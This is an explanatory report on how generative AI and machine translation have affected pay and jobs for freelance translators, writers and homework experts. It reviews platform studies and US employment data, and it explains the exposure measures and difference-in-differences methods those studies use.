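# Translation, Tutoring and Homework Help as Early Evidence of AI Labor Substitution

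## What labor substitution means and how it is measured

Labor substitution happens when a buyer uses a machine for work they paid, or would have paid, a person to do. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code on request, has made this cheap wherever the product is words. Translators, writers of language exercises, homework experts and online tutors were among the first people whose product a chatbot could supply at almost no cost, and their markets hold some of the earliest evidence of how substitution affects pay and employment.

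In translation, the buyer is a company, a public body or a private person, often acting through an agency that passes the text to a freelancer. Translation is usually priced by the word. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, questioned 176 freelance translators in Belgium, who described 223 working relationships with agencies. In 185 of these, the translator was paid per word of the original text. For language courses and apps, the company behind the product pays writers and translators, many of them contractors, to produce exercises on terms that vary with the contract. The learner never deals with these writers and translators.

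Homework help websites charged students a subscription and paid experts for each question they answered. Chegg's *Job Description* for its "subject experts", who could be students themselves, offered remote part-time work paid by the question. Chegg has since closed that operation, on 18 March 2026 according to MoneyPantry, a side-income website that cites the company's shutdown notice. In live tutoring, the learner or a parent pays by the lesson or hour, and a marketplace that matches them with a tutor keeps a share of the fee.

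Translation, tutoring and homework help are small trades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* profile puts the whole US occupation at about 73,900 jobs in 2025. Economists studied these trades first because customers order and pay for one document or answer at a time. They can give the next order to a machine without dismissing anyone. Many of the workers are freelancers, whose clients owe them no notice. The platforms where they find work also keep dated records of jobs and payments.

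Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the economists behind an early study of Upwork, one of the largest online freelance marketplaces, contrasts freelancing with ordinary employment. An employee's contract changes slowly and covers many tasks, such as email, meetings, managing subordinates and dealing with clients. If software takes over one of them, the employee stays on the payroll and the employment statistics do not change. Freelancers often finish several projects a month, so a fall in demand shows up in the data quickly.

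Official figures cover freelance translators poorly. Self-employed workers hold 28% of US interpreter and translator jobs, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves them out of its wage data. Companies also don't include contractors in their headcount, so a company that stops sending them work has no layoffs to report.

### Substitution, complement and exposure

A complement is a technology that makes a worker's labor more valuable instead of replacing it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the economic literature, contrasts the self-checkout machine, which replaces a cashier, with the autopilot, which works alongside a pilot.

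One technology can both replace and complement workers within a single job. The standard model breaks a job into tasks, and the firm assigns each one to the worker or the machine, whichever is cheaper. Since the product needs every task, the tasks left to people still matter, but pay for them can rise or fall. If the machine does the easy tasks and leaves the expert ones, fewer people can do the remaining work and pay may rise. Pay tends to fall if the machine supplies the expertise, because more people then qualify. A translator who uses a machine for the first draft of a contract could see either result, depending on how much skill it takes to check the draft.

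Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It does not measure job loss. Most researchers use the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led from OpenAI. For the study, human raters and the model GPT-4 sorted the tasks in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of what each occupation involves. They labeled a task E1 if a chatbot alone could cut the time it takes by at least half, without any change in quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They labeled it E2 if that saving would need extra software built on the underlying model, and E0 if there was no such saving. The main score adds the share of E1 tasks to half the share of E2 tasks, so an occupation with four E1 tasks, four E2 tasks and two E0 tasks scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. On this measure, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least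 a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with more than half exposed.

Eloundou and colleagues state that the score does not distinguish helping workers from displacing them. A translator who drafts twice as fast with a chatbot and one who has lost their clients get the same score because they share an occupation. The employment data behind the 80% and 19% figures also mainly cover people who are not self-employed, which leaves out much of the workforce this report covers.

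The scores also depend on the model doing the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication that ran the 2023 rubric through three newer models and got average exposure figures that differed by a factor of up to 3.6. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) keeps the threshold of halving the time a task takes, but has the rater assume a chatbot that can work in a browser and carry out several steps on its own.

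Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures actual use. It counts a task as covered only if enough people use Claude for it at work, and it gives automated use full weight and assistance half weight. By this measure, 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are covered, while a language model could in theory speed up 94%.

### Losing a task, losing pay, losing a job

A translator loses a task when a machine writes the draft she used to write. She loses pay when the client cuts the price as a result or sends her fewer words to translate, and she loses her job when the work stops altogether. An employee's job loss has a date and usually leaves an official record, but a freelancer's may be only a series of months with little work.

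Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 50,000 words a month, which makes $5,000. Machine drafts arrive, her rate falls by 40% to 6 cents, and because translation is now cheaper her clients order 20% more of it. She handles 60,000 words and earns $3,600. In general:

earnings after ÷ earnings before = (1 − 0.40) × (1 + 0.20) = 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72

The translator's income is down 28%, though she is producing more than ever. No job has been lost, so a count of translators would show no change. The 40% cut in her rate is hypothetical but plausible. In the Belgian survey, the median agency rate from English into French was €0.09 a word for translation and €0.05 for post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft.

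Whether she earns less per hour depends on her speed. Suppose she used to translate 500 words an hour, so the old month took 100 hours at $50 an hour. If correcting machine drafts doubles her speed, the new month takes 60 hours at $60 an hour, and her difficulty is finding work for the other 40 hours. If the drafts are poor and she manages only 600 words an hour, she works the same 100 hours at $36 an hour. She needs to work at about 833 words an hour (500 ÷ 0.6) to match her old hourly earnings.

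Workers may not benefit from working faster for long. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi platform freelancers, concludes that when clients and workers use the same tools, prices come to be based on the faster time. It advises researchers to study what clients pay as well as how fast workers produce.

Earnings can also hold up after prices fall if customers buy enough more. After a 40% price cut, volume has to rise by 67% to keep income the same (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67), and any further increase raises the translator's income. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat this as one of the main ways automation has added jobs, with productivity lowering prices and employment growing when buyers respond by purchasing much more, in the same trade or elsewhere.

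Machines can do the extra translation, so growth in volume need not mean more work for translators. Machine translation on eBay significantly increased cross-border trade, according to research cited in the Brookings article, and it seems unlikely that many sellers would otherwise have hired a translator for a listing. Where nobody would have paid a person, the machine translation meets new demand and does not count as labor substitution. Growth in the number of words translated worldwide is therefore weak evidence of either gains or losses for translators. The useful measure is the number of words that people are still paid to translate, multiplied by the price per word.

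### The dates of the technology

A before-and-after comparison needs a date, and for language work there are several candidates.

- **2010:** Google releases its Translate service, until then a website, as a phone app. Rough translation becomes free and portable.
- **2016:** Google moves Translate to neural machine translation, in which a neural network processes whole sentences. The older statistical systems had pieced them together from phrases. Output becomes more fluent, and more of it is worth a human's time to correct.
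- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which passes 100 million users within a couple of months. One free tool can now translate, write exercises, answer homework questions and hold a conversation with a learner.
- **2026:** Chatbots work as agents, using a browser and other software to complete jobs of many steps.

Translators have thus had capable machine translation for more than a decade, whereas homework experts and tutors faced most of the change at once. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) note that the length of task that leading models complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019. They regard the launch of ChatGPT as a jump in public awareness of a technology that was already improving steadily.

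### Difference-in-differences

Suppose translators on some platform earn less in 2023 than in 2022. AI may be the cause, but so may the end of the pandemic boom in online work or a general slowdown. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in earnings for a control group of similar workers whom the technology affected little. The figures in this table are invented.

| Average monthly earnings | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
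|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | $2,000 | $1,500 | −$500 |
| Construction designers (control group) | $1,000 | $900 | −$100 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −$400 |

The designers lost $100 without much help from AI, so the method assumes that translators would have lost $100 as well and would have earned $1,900. They earned $1,500, and the remaining $400 is the estimated effect:

effect = (translators after − translators before) − (control after − control before)

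The platform studies of translators work on this principle; *AI and Jobs* (2023), for one, matches them with freelancers in construction design.

This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the technology, the average outcome of both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups may start at different levels, as they do in the table. Researchers cannot check the assumption directly because they cannot observe what would have happened to translators in 2023 without ChatGPT.

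The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in dollars or percentages. If the slowdown cut everyone's earnings by the same percentage, here 10%, translators' earnings would have fallen to $1,800 without AI, and the effect of AI would be $300. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that trends parallel in wages need not be parallel in the logarithm of wages, which economists usually use for percentage changes. This matters most when the two groups start with very different earnings.

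*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out two further conditions. The treatment must have no effect before it arrives, and it must not spill over into the control group. The second condition seems easy to violate in a freelance market, where people can change trades. If translators who have lost work start bidding for design jobs and push designers' earnings down by $50, then the slowdown caused only the other $50 of the designers' loss, and the true effect on translators was $450 rather than $400. This kind of spillover leads to an underestimate of translators' losses.

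The usual safeguard is to compare the two groups over the months before the event. If they moved together then, the assumption looks more plausible. Roth and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this check, since such tests often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence.

The check failed in a study by Frank and colleagues, who used monthly US unemployment insurance records for 22 broad occupation groups. The risk of unemployment in AI-exposed groups began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. When they dated treatment to November 2022, they estimated a large and highly significant rise in risk from AI exposure. But when their model also accounted for how exposed occupations respond to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve had started raising eight months before the launch, the post-launch exposure terms were no longer significant and added almost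 nothing to the model's explanatory power.

That is a serious warning for any study that treats the launch date as a clean experiment, but it does not settle the question for freelancers. The records cover people who claim unemployment benefits, in groups so broad that translators are counted with performers and athletes, and they would not include the translator who lost 28% of her income.

### Annual rates of decline

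The cases in these markets come with different time spans: a company may report revenue three years apart, and a census may count an occupation ten years apart. To compare them it helps to convert each into the constant yearly percentage change that links the two measurements:

annual rate = (V1/V0)^(1/t) − 1

Here V0 is the earlier value, V1 the later one and t the number of years between them. Revenue that halves in three years gives 0.5^(1/3) − 1, or −20.6% a year. Dividing 50% by three would give 16.7%, which is too low because each year's fall starts from a smaller base.

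The compound annual growth rate uses only the first and last values, so the choice of starting year can greatly change the result. For example, a hypothetical tutoring company might have revenue of $80 million in 2019, $120 million in 2021 when schools were closed, and $60 million in 2025. Its revenue shrank by 15.9% a year measured from 2021, but by 4.7% a year measured from 2019. A reader who knew only the first figure and ChatGPT's release date would blame AI for much of the decline caused by schools reopening.

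## Freelance translators on online platforms after ChatGPT

*AI and Jobs*, by Dandan Qiao, Huaxia Rui and Qian Xiong, is the most detailed study of freelance translators. They estimate that ChatGPT cut translators' earnings on a large freelance platform by about 30% within ten months. Economists who studied similar platforms over nearly the same period found losses as small as 2% for text work. Much of the gap comes from which workers each team included and what it measured, and the 30% estimate is less reliable than it looks.

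### How a coefficient becomes a 30% fall

Qiao and colleagues studied an unnamed platform that connects clients and freelancers in more than 180 countries and allows freelancers to use ChatGPT. The platform shows each freelancer's full work history, including the dates and price of every job. They collected histories for 7,181 freelancers in translation and localization (adapting a text or product to a local market). They used 6,293 construction designers as the control group because exposure research ranks construction among the industries that ChatGPT affects least.

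The data run from May 2022 to October 2023. The economists left out November and December 2022 to avoid the holidays and any early reaction to ChatGPT's launch, so they compare six months before it with ten months after. They also dropped freelancers who had taken no job before November 2022. Then they paired translators with designers who had similar experience, jobs, prices and ratings before the launch, and discarded anyone without a close match, which left 2,276 people. If half of them are translators, as one-to-one pairing implies, the estimate is based on about a fifth of the active translators. The translators in the sample charged more per job than the average translator on the platform.

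The regression has one row per person per month:

log(earnings) = β × (translator, after the launch) + person effect + month effect + time on the platform + error

The person effect takes out whatever is constant about a freelancer, such as her languages. The month effect takes out whatever hit both groups in the same month. β is then the difference-in-differences estimate, and it came to −0.353. Since earnings are in logs, β becomes a percentage only after exponentiation:

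e^(−0.353) = 0.703, and 1 − 0.703 = 29.7%

Translators earned about 30% less than they would have if they had kept pace with the designers, though the margin of error is wide, from roughly 19% to 39%. The same regression on the number of jobs gives a coefficient of −0.094, a fall of 9.0%.

The estimated fall in earnings is smaller in two of the economists' own checks. It is 24% when they let each occupation follow its own time trend, and 15.5% when they replace the one-to-one pairs with weighted blends of control workers. They found no significant difference between the groups in the months before the launch, but the monthly estimates are so noisy that the test could hardly have detected one. In June 2022, translators' earnings relative to designers' were about 28% higher than in October, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Roth and colleagues warn about this weakness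 in such tests.

The 29.7% estimate also depends on how the regression treats months without a translation job, which make up 81% of translators' monthly records. Zero has no logarithm, so a regression that keeps those months has to add a small amount, normally one dollar, to every figure. On that scale, a translator who goes from $250 a month to nothing drops by 5.5, while one whose income falls from $250 to $175 drops by only 0.36. If about 6 in every 100 monthly records went from $250 to zero and nothing else changed, the coefficient would be close to −0.353, or a 29.7% fall. With earnings in cents, the same loss of work would give about −0.65, or a 48% fall. The estimate therefore mainly reflects more translators going a whole month without a job, and its exact size depends partly on the unit used for earnings.

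The 9% fall in jobs has a related problem, because it is a fall in jobs plus one. The average translator in the data took 0.43 translation jobs a month. A 9% fall from 1.43 is 0.13 jobs, which is 30% of 0.43. This rough calculation from sample averages suggests that translators lost a good deal more than a tenth of their jobs. Adding one to the job count may therefore explain most of the gap between 9% fewer jobs and 30% less money, which looks like evidence of falling prices.

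Translators in the full sample earned an average of $112 a month from translation on the site, so they presumably had other clients, whom the data do not cover. In the data, a translator who moved her best client off the platform to avoid its fee looks the same as one who lost the client to ChatGPT. The earnings figure also covers only translation, which made up 64.5% of the jobs that translators accepted. A translator who made up for lost translation work by writing marketing copy on the same site would still appear to have lost income.

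Translators with more than the median number of past translation jobs lost 13.6% of their jobs by the plus-one measure, compared with 4.3% for the rest. Qiao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may translate well enough that experience no longer wins work, or that experienced translators may have anticipated its effects and begun to leave. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Whether a translator lived in the United States made no significant difference, as one would expect if the loss came from clients needing less translation.

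### Web developers and the inflection point

Qiao and colleagues ran the same regression on web developers, again with construction designers as the control group, and got the opposite result. Developers took 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more after the launch. The economists attribute this to the mix of planning, design, coding and debugging in a web project. In 2023 ChatGPT could speed up some of this work but could not produce a finished site, as it could a finished translation.

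They go on to propose that the two occupations are at different points on the same path. AI first helps an occupation by making its workers faster. Past a certain level, which they call the inflection point, each further improvement hurts, because clients use the machine directly. Their model has *n* identical workers selling the same service. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in each job, so a job that used to cost the worker *c* in time and effort now costs (1 − *a*)*c*. The price is

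p = S(a) − b × (total number of jobs supplied)

S(*a*) stands for how much clients are willing to pay for human work in general, and it falls as AI improves. Each worker chooses how many jobs to do, given what the others do. In equilibrium,

jobs per worker = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] ÷ [b(n + 1)]

and a worker's profit is *b* times the square of that number. A small improvement in AI reduces the cost of a job in proportion to *c* and reduces what clients will pay in proportion to the slope of S. Workers gain as long as the cost saving is larger. The inflection point is where the two are equal.

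Suppose S(*a*) = 100 − 60*a*², with *c* = 40, *b* = 1 and nine workers. These numbers are invented.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs per worker | Profit per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 1/3 | 6.7 | 44 |
| 2/3 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 |

In this case, the inflection point comes when AI can do one third of the tasks. After that, workers' gains from AI shrink, reaching zero when it can do two thirds. Beyond two thirds, workers are worse off than they would be without AI.

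The single inflection point follows from the model's assumptions. Qiao and colleagues assume that demand for human work falls slowly at first and then faster, as clients recommend the tools to each other and firms build specialized software. They also assume that at full automation the loss of demand outweighs the saving in cost. If enough clients kept insisting on a human, this second assumption would fail and the occupation might never pass its inflection point. The model also holds the number of workers fixed, so it leaves out people who enter a trade because AI has made it easier.

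The model predicts that workers in one occupation first gain from AI and then lose, so testing it requires following the same workers over time. Comparing two occupations cannot test it, because gains for developers and losses for translators fit equally well with a simpler view, in which AI always complements development and always replaces translation.

Qiao and colleagues collected data on eleven more occupations and treated the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 as another jump in AI's abilities. Business writers lost about as much as translators. Language tutors and interpreters, whom the platform groups together, took fewer jobs, but their fall in earnings was not statistically significant. The other ten of the 13 occupations all gained.

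Some of these gains are implausibly large. Photographers' earnings rose by 177% relative to construction designers', and those of marketing and brand strategists by 249%. A text chatbot is unlikely to have nearly tripled photographers' income in 2023. More likely, construction designers had a bad year, perhaps because rising interest rates slowed building, and the treatment of zeros exaggerated the difference. In that case all ten gains are overstated, including the web developers', and the translators' loss is understated. A different control group would probably not change the ranking of occupations, with translation and writing at the bottom, but it might change which occupations count as winners and which as losers, and the model depends on that division.

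The GPT-4 test is weak for other reasons. Information security, financial planning, community management and corporate law gained after ChatGPT's release and lost after GPT-4's, as the model predicts for occupations that have just passed their inflection point. However, none of the four later earnings losses is statistically significant. The model also predicts that no occupation will go from losing to gaining. None did, but only three of the 13 lost after ChatGPT's release, so the prediction could be tested on only those three. And since GPT-4 followed ChatGPT by three and a half months, late adoption of ChatGPT by clients would look like an effect of GPT-4. The inflection point remains a reasonable conjecture, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot predict when a given occupation will reach it.

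### What happened to postings and bids

Two teams that counted job postings found that demand for programming fell along with demand for writing. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, collected almost 1.4 million posts from a leading freelance platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023, and grouped them by the skills clients asked for. Their "automation-prone" group contained writing, engineering, and software, app and web development. Their control group contained data entry, audio services and video services, which they class as manual work.

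Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, job posts for automation-prone work had fallen by 21% relative to the control group. Posts for writing fell by 30%, software and web development by 21%, and engineering by 10%. The study excluded translation because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it. The widely cited 21% figure therefore doesn't cover translators, although the result for writing is a plausible guide to how clients who needed text behaved.

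The contradiction with Qiao and colleagues over web developers can be only partly explained. Demirci and colleagues counted only advertised fixed-price jobs, while Qiao and colleagues followed developers already established on the platform, where the average web job paid over $2,200. These developers could earn more even as the number of small advertised jobs shrank. The construction designers' bad year would also widen the gap.

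Demirci and colleagues' raw numbers also show why the end of the pandemic boom matters. Posts fell after November 2022 in all six types of work, including the three in the control group. The average log of weekly posts per country fell by 0.49 for writing and by 0.24, about half as much, for data entry, which is in the control group. Subtracting the control group's decline therefore removes about half of the fall in writing. If ChatGPT also replaced some data entry work, this subtracts too much, and the true effect is larger than the estimate.

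Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, looked at both sides of the market, using all the postings, bids and completed contracts on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. They sorted jobs by skill into 1,082 submarkets and split them by how closely the skills matched what language models do. In the more exposed submarkets, after the launch and relative to the others:

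- job postings fell by about 20%
- freelancers' bids fell by about 16%
- the total value of completed contracts fell by about 27%
- the average number of bids per job rose by about 15%

Liu and colleagues report the first three as 22.1%, 16.8% and 31.5% because they read the coefficients directly as percentages. The figures above use the same exponential conversion as the 29.7%.

In a separate month-by-month analysis of the exposed submarkets, postings dropped about 10% at the launch and then a further 5% a month. Bids did not drop at the launch but declined by about 3.5% a month afterward. Clients could try ChatGPT the same week, while freelancers who depended on the platform kept bidding for the remaining jobs. Liu and colleagues argue that AI itself encouraged this continued bidding, because a freelancer who can finish a job in half the time will accept a lower chance of winning it. Workers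 can therefore lose income both because there are fewer jobs and because they have more rivals for each one.

Liu and colleagues also found many freelancers moving into programming, which paid about 44% more per job and which ChatGPT had made easier to enter. Demand for programming had fallen about as much as demand for other exposed work, but bids for it fell much less. Established earners in exposed submarkets who did not move into programming lost 20.8% of their monthly income on the platform. Liu and colleagues put the loss at about $1,230 a year, or 18% of GDP per head in the developing economies where 92% of the freelancers lived. Those who moved earned about 12% more per bid, and highly rated freelancers were much more likely to move. This may explain part of the puzzle about experienced translators. If the best of them moved to other work on the same site, they would appear in Qiao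 and colleagues' figures as translators who had lost jobs.

Liu and colleagues repeated their test with a false launch date, 30 November 2021, and found no effect, so an ordinary year-end dip cannot be the cause. But their exposed group covers 917 of the 1,082 submarkets, and although it includes translation, they give no separate figure for it.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, who summarize their Upwork study in the Brookings article, found by far the smallest declines. They compared freelancers in copyediting, proofreading and other text-heavy work with freelancers in administrative services, video editing and data entry. After ChatGPT's launch, the text workers signed about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5% less. The economists had only six to eight months of data, and the losses were still growing when it ended. They, too, give no separate figure for translators.

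Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with better client feedback and longer records lost more contracts and income than others in the same occupation. They suggest that a weaker freelancer with ChatGPT can now produce something close to a top freelancer's work, so clients stop paying extra for reputation. They also found losses of the same size among graphic designers after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney launched in 2022. This makes a post-pandemic slump a less likely explanation, because it would have had to hit designers and copyeditors at different times, each just after the relevant software came out.

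*Winners and losers of generative AI*, by Ole Teutloff and colleagues, divides a platform's job postings into 116 clusters of skills. They had GPT-4o label each cluster as replaceable by language models, complemented by them, or unaffected. Demand for skills labeled replaceable, including writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% relative to the projected trend, with the sharpest falls in short-term jobs. Demand for work such as chatbot development held up or rose, and total demand on the platform was higher after ChatGPT's launch than before it, so a general slump is a poor explanation for the losses in writing and translation.

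A client can judge a chatbot's translation of a two-page document in minutes. A long project involves terminology, revisions and someone to answer for mistakes, and a client has more to lose by trying a chatbot on it.

### Why the estimates run from 2% to 30%

| Study | Exposed group | What the researchers counted | Change | Separate figure for translators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui, Reshef and Zhou | Copyediting, proofreading, other text work | New contracts; earnings | −2%; −5% | No |
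| Qiao and colleagues | Translation and localization | Jobs accepted; earnings from them | −9%; −30% | Yes |
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing, software, engineering | Fixed-price job posts | −21% | No, left out on purpose |
| Liu and colleagues | 917 of 1,082 submarkets | Job posts; contract value | −20%; −27% | No |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Skills that AI can replace | Job posts | −20% to −50% | Named within the group |

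Estimates vary partly because the exposed groups contain different mixes of work. Using one platform and one method, Demirci and colleagues found declines of 30% for writing and 10% for engineering. Translation is close to an extreme case because a client can hand the whole job to the machine, so a group of only translators should show a larger loss than one that also includes editors.

The choice of outcome probably accounts for more of the difference between studies. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, only about a quarter of job posts ended in a hire. If the clients who switched to ChatGPT were mostly people who would have advertised and then hired nobody, posts could fall by a fifth while contracts hardly changed. Earnings usually fall further than contracts, as in both studies that followed individual freelancers. Adding one to counts before taking logarithms also distorts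 the results. The effect is large when the typical freelancer has no job in most months, but small for Liu and colleagues, whose submarkets typically had about 20 posts a month.

Timing explains only part of the difference between the studies' estimates, because all the study periods with known dates end between mid-2023 and October 2023. But the losses were growing month by month, so even a slightly longer study period raises the average loss. Qiao and colleagues estimate that the fall in translators' jobs grew from 7.4% in January 2023 to 12.5% in September.

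The 2% and 30% figures do not contradict each other, because the 2% describes contracts in a mixed group of text workers over half a year, while the 30% describes translation income among translators who resembled construction designers. Qiao and colleagues' range can fairly be read as a 15% to 30% fall in translators' platform earnings during 2023, and the postings data for writing make that plausible. However, the estimate comes from one study of one platform, with a doubtful control group. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also caution that freelance platforms account for only a small part of the labor market.

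### What data from 2025 and 2026 add

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studies the buyers of freelance work using data from Ramp, his employer, whose cards and invoicing software record payments by thousands of US businesses. The share of these businesses' total spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025.

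Stevens estimates that the businesses that used freelancers most spent only three cents more on AI for every dollar they stopped spending on marketplaces. That would be a very large saving, but his study design cannot establish it. He selected businesses because they were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped by 2025 anyway. The heaviest users were already spending unusually large amounts in late 2021, so part of their later decline may be a return to normal. Some businesses may have hired employees or gone to freelancers directly, and he cannot see the cost of staff who now do the work with AI. He does not break the spending down by type of work, so he gives no figure for translation.

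The best long-run evidence is from *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. The study gave each of 102 job categories an exposure score instead of comparing two groups. The score is the share of E1 tasks in the closest occupation that Eloundou and colleagues rated. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20, and translation 0.80, the highest on the platform.

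After ChatGPT's launch, contracts in the most exposed categories fell by 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure. In the last four quarters, from April 2025 to March 2026, the gap was 9.6%. The early losses therefore persisted, and the first studies understated them because they covered short periods. The gap grew slowly, though, considering how much the models improved over those years.

Both figures come from a straight line that Siddiq and Zhang fit through all the categories, not from a separate estimate for translators. Translation sits at the top end of that line, and translators could have lost much more than the line indicates. Siddiq and Zhang also add one to each contract count, and more than half of the quarterly records contain no contract. For someone who averaged one contract a quarter, a 7% fall in the adjusted count means about 14% fewer contracts.

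The study mainly examines what clients now pay attention to when they hire. It uses a model to predict each freelancer's contracts from their profile, and measures how much of the prediction comes from their self-description, credentials, reputation and posted hourly rate. In the most exposed categories, the first three factors together lost 7.8% of their importance relative to unexposed work, while the hourly rate gained 1.1%. By the last four quarters, the figures were 10.1% and 1.8%. The advantage of freelancers with strong profiles over those with weak ones also shrank by about a tenth in that final year, and demand moved toward cheaper workers.

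This supports what Hui and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues saw in 2023, when the most established freelancers lost the most. Clients increasingly seem to treat exposed work as a standard product and choose the lowest price. Siddiq and Zhang have only one posted rate per worker, from March 2026, so they cannot tell whether translators have cut their rates since 2022. The Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* suggest one way it could happen. Most used AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people.

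Low prices can also delay substitution. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, argues that a firm has little reason to automate while platform labor is cheap and AI tools still make mistakes. An American firm gave one of the workers interviewed another role as it automated. She was grateful for the role but frustrated by the unequal pay and benefits that made people like her attractive to keep. If this pattern is common, stable contract numbers in poorer countries may reflect low wages more than the limits of the software.

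The largest gap in the long-run data is freelancers who have left the platform. Siddiq and Zhang started from the profiles visible on Upwork in March 2026 and kept those with a contract in 2022. Their sample therefore omits anyone who closed her account before March 2026, whether she had lost her clients or taken them elsewhere. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) cites 2024 research by Yiu and colleagues in which freelancers responded to generative AI by bidding less, looking for new niches and in some cases leaving the platform. If translators closed their accounts more often than photographers did, the true loss of work among people translating on Upwork in 2022 is larger than 9.6%.

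## Google Translate and translator jobs in the United States

The platform studies begin with ChatGPT, but translators had already been competing with free software for years. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, economic historians at Oxford, compare 695 local labor markets across the United States starting in 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. Translator employment did worse in places where adoption of Google Translate was higher. In *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, Frey estimates that employers added about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than they otherwise would have.

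Machine translation was decades old by 2010. Frey traces it to a 1954 experiment on an IBM computer. In 1966 the influential ALPAC report cast doubt on whether it could work, and research funding fell. Babel Fish brought free online translation to the public in 1997, and Google Translate followed in 2006. According to Frey, use spread quickly once Google Translate was available as a phone app and in Google's Chrome browser.

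### How the comparison works

The app reached the whole country at once, so there were no untouched cities to serve as a control group. Llanos-Paredes and Frey instead compared places where use grew a lot with places where it grew less. According to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, they measured use with Google search data and took employment from the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. Each 1% increase in use was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translator employment. If use rises by 10% more in one city than in another, and translator jobs grow by 15% in the city with the smaller increase, the estimate implies growth of about 8% in the other.

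This comparison could overstate or understate the app's effect on translators. In a city with few translators, people may use the app because they cannot find anyone to hire, so the shortage would cause the use. In a city with many new immigrants, demand may be higher for both the app and human translators, which would hide any harm the app does.

Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrumental variable, something that raised use of the app in some places and had no other connection with translators' jobs. For example, hilly terrain might have delayed fast mobile internet in some cities. Suppose flat cities ended up with 10% more use of Google Translate and translator job growth 6 percentage points lower. If terrain affects translators only through the app, each 1% increase in use lowers job growth by 0.6 points (6 ÷ 10). People's other reasons for using the app don't affect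 this estimate, because it relies only on the differences that terrain produced.

The weak point is the assumption that the instrument has no other connection to translator jobs. Fast internet also makes it easier to send documents to a cheaper translator abroad, so the imaginary instrument above would fail. No statistical test can fully rule out such routes. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found the same negative relationship with their instrument, and they also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where the app should have had no effect. An apparent loss there would suggest that something else was driving the result.

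wxrks, a translation vendor, has criticized the use of search interest to measure how much people use Google Translate. It objected that "the average Joe" uses the tool to read a web page, while large companies buy translation through long-term contracts and procurement teams. The vendor has a stake in the matter, but its point is fair, since search interest is at best a rough indicator of what paying clients do. If the measure is merely imprecise, the estimated effect on translators is probably too small, because random error blurs the difference between high-use and low-use cities. A more serious problem would arise if search interest also tracked something else that affects translators, such as the number of students or tourists.

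Translators can also work for clients in other cities. If a client in Chicago switches to Google Translate and stops using a translator in Miami, app use rises in Chicago but the job is lost in Miami, so comparing cities understates the loss. But if an agency moves its staff from a high-use city to a low-use one, the move shows up as a loss even though the country has as many translators as before. The national figure of 28,000 depends on these effects being small or canceling out.

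Evidence from a different method makes an effect before ChatGPT more believable. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* uses Google's switch to neural translation in 2016 and 2017 as a natural experiment on a large online labor market, so it does not depend on search data. It compares language pairs, which Google upgraded at different times. After the switch, the number of paid human translations fell, both across the market and for individual translators. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the study found a fall of 13% to 20% in "analytic", or regular, translations. Like the later platform studies, this one covers a single site.

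### Jobs that employers never added

The 28,000 missing jobs average about 2,150 a year over 13 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 interpreters and translators in the US in 2023, according to Slator, a news site for the translation industry. Adding the missing jobs would bring the total to about 106,000, so employment was roughly a quarter lower than it would have been. The comparison is approximate because the Bureau and the Census Bureau count the occupation differently.

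The estimate describes slower growth in translator jobs, so it could be correct even if no translator lost a job. A hospital whose two translators can handle more documents with software may never advertise for a third. A company may not replace a translator who retires, and a student who might have become a translator may study something else. None of these cases involves a dismissal or a claim for unemployment benefits.

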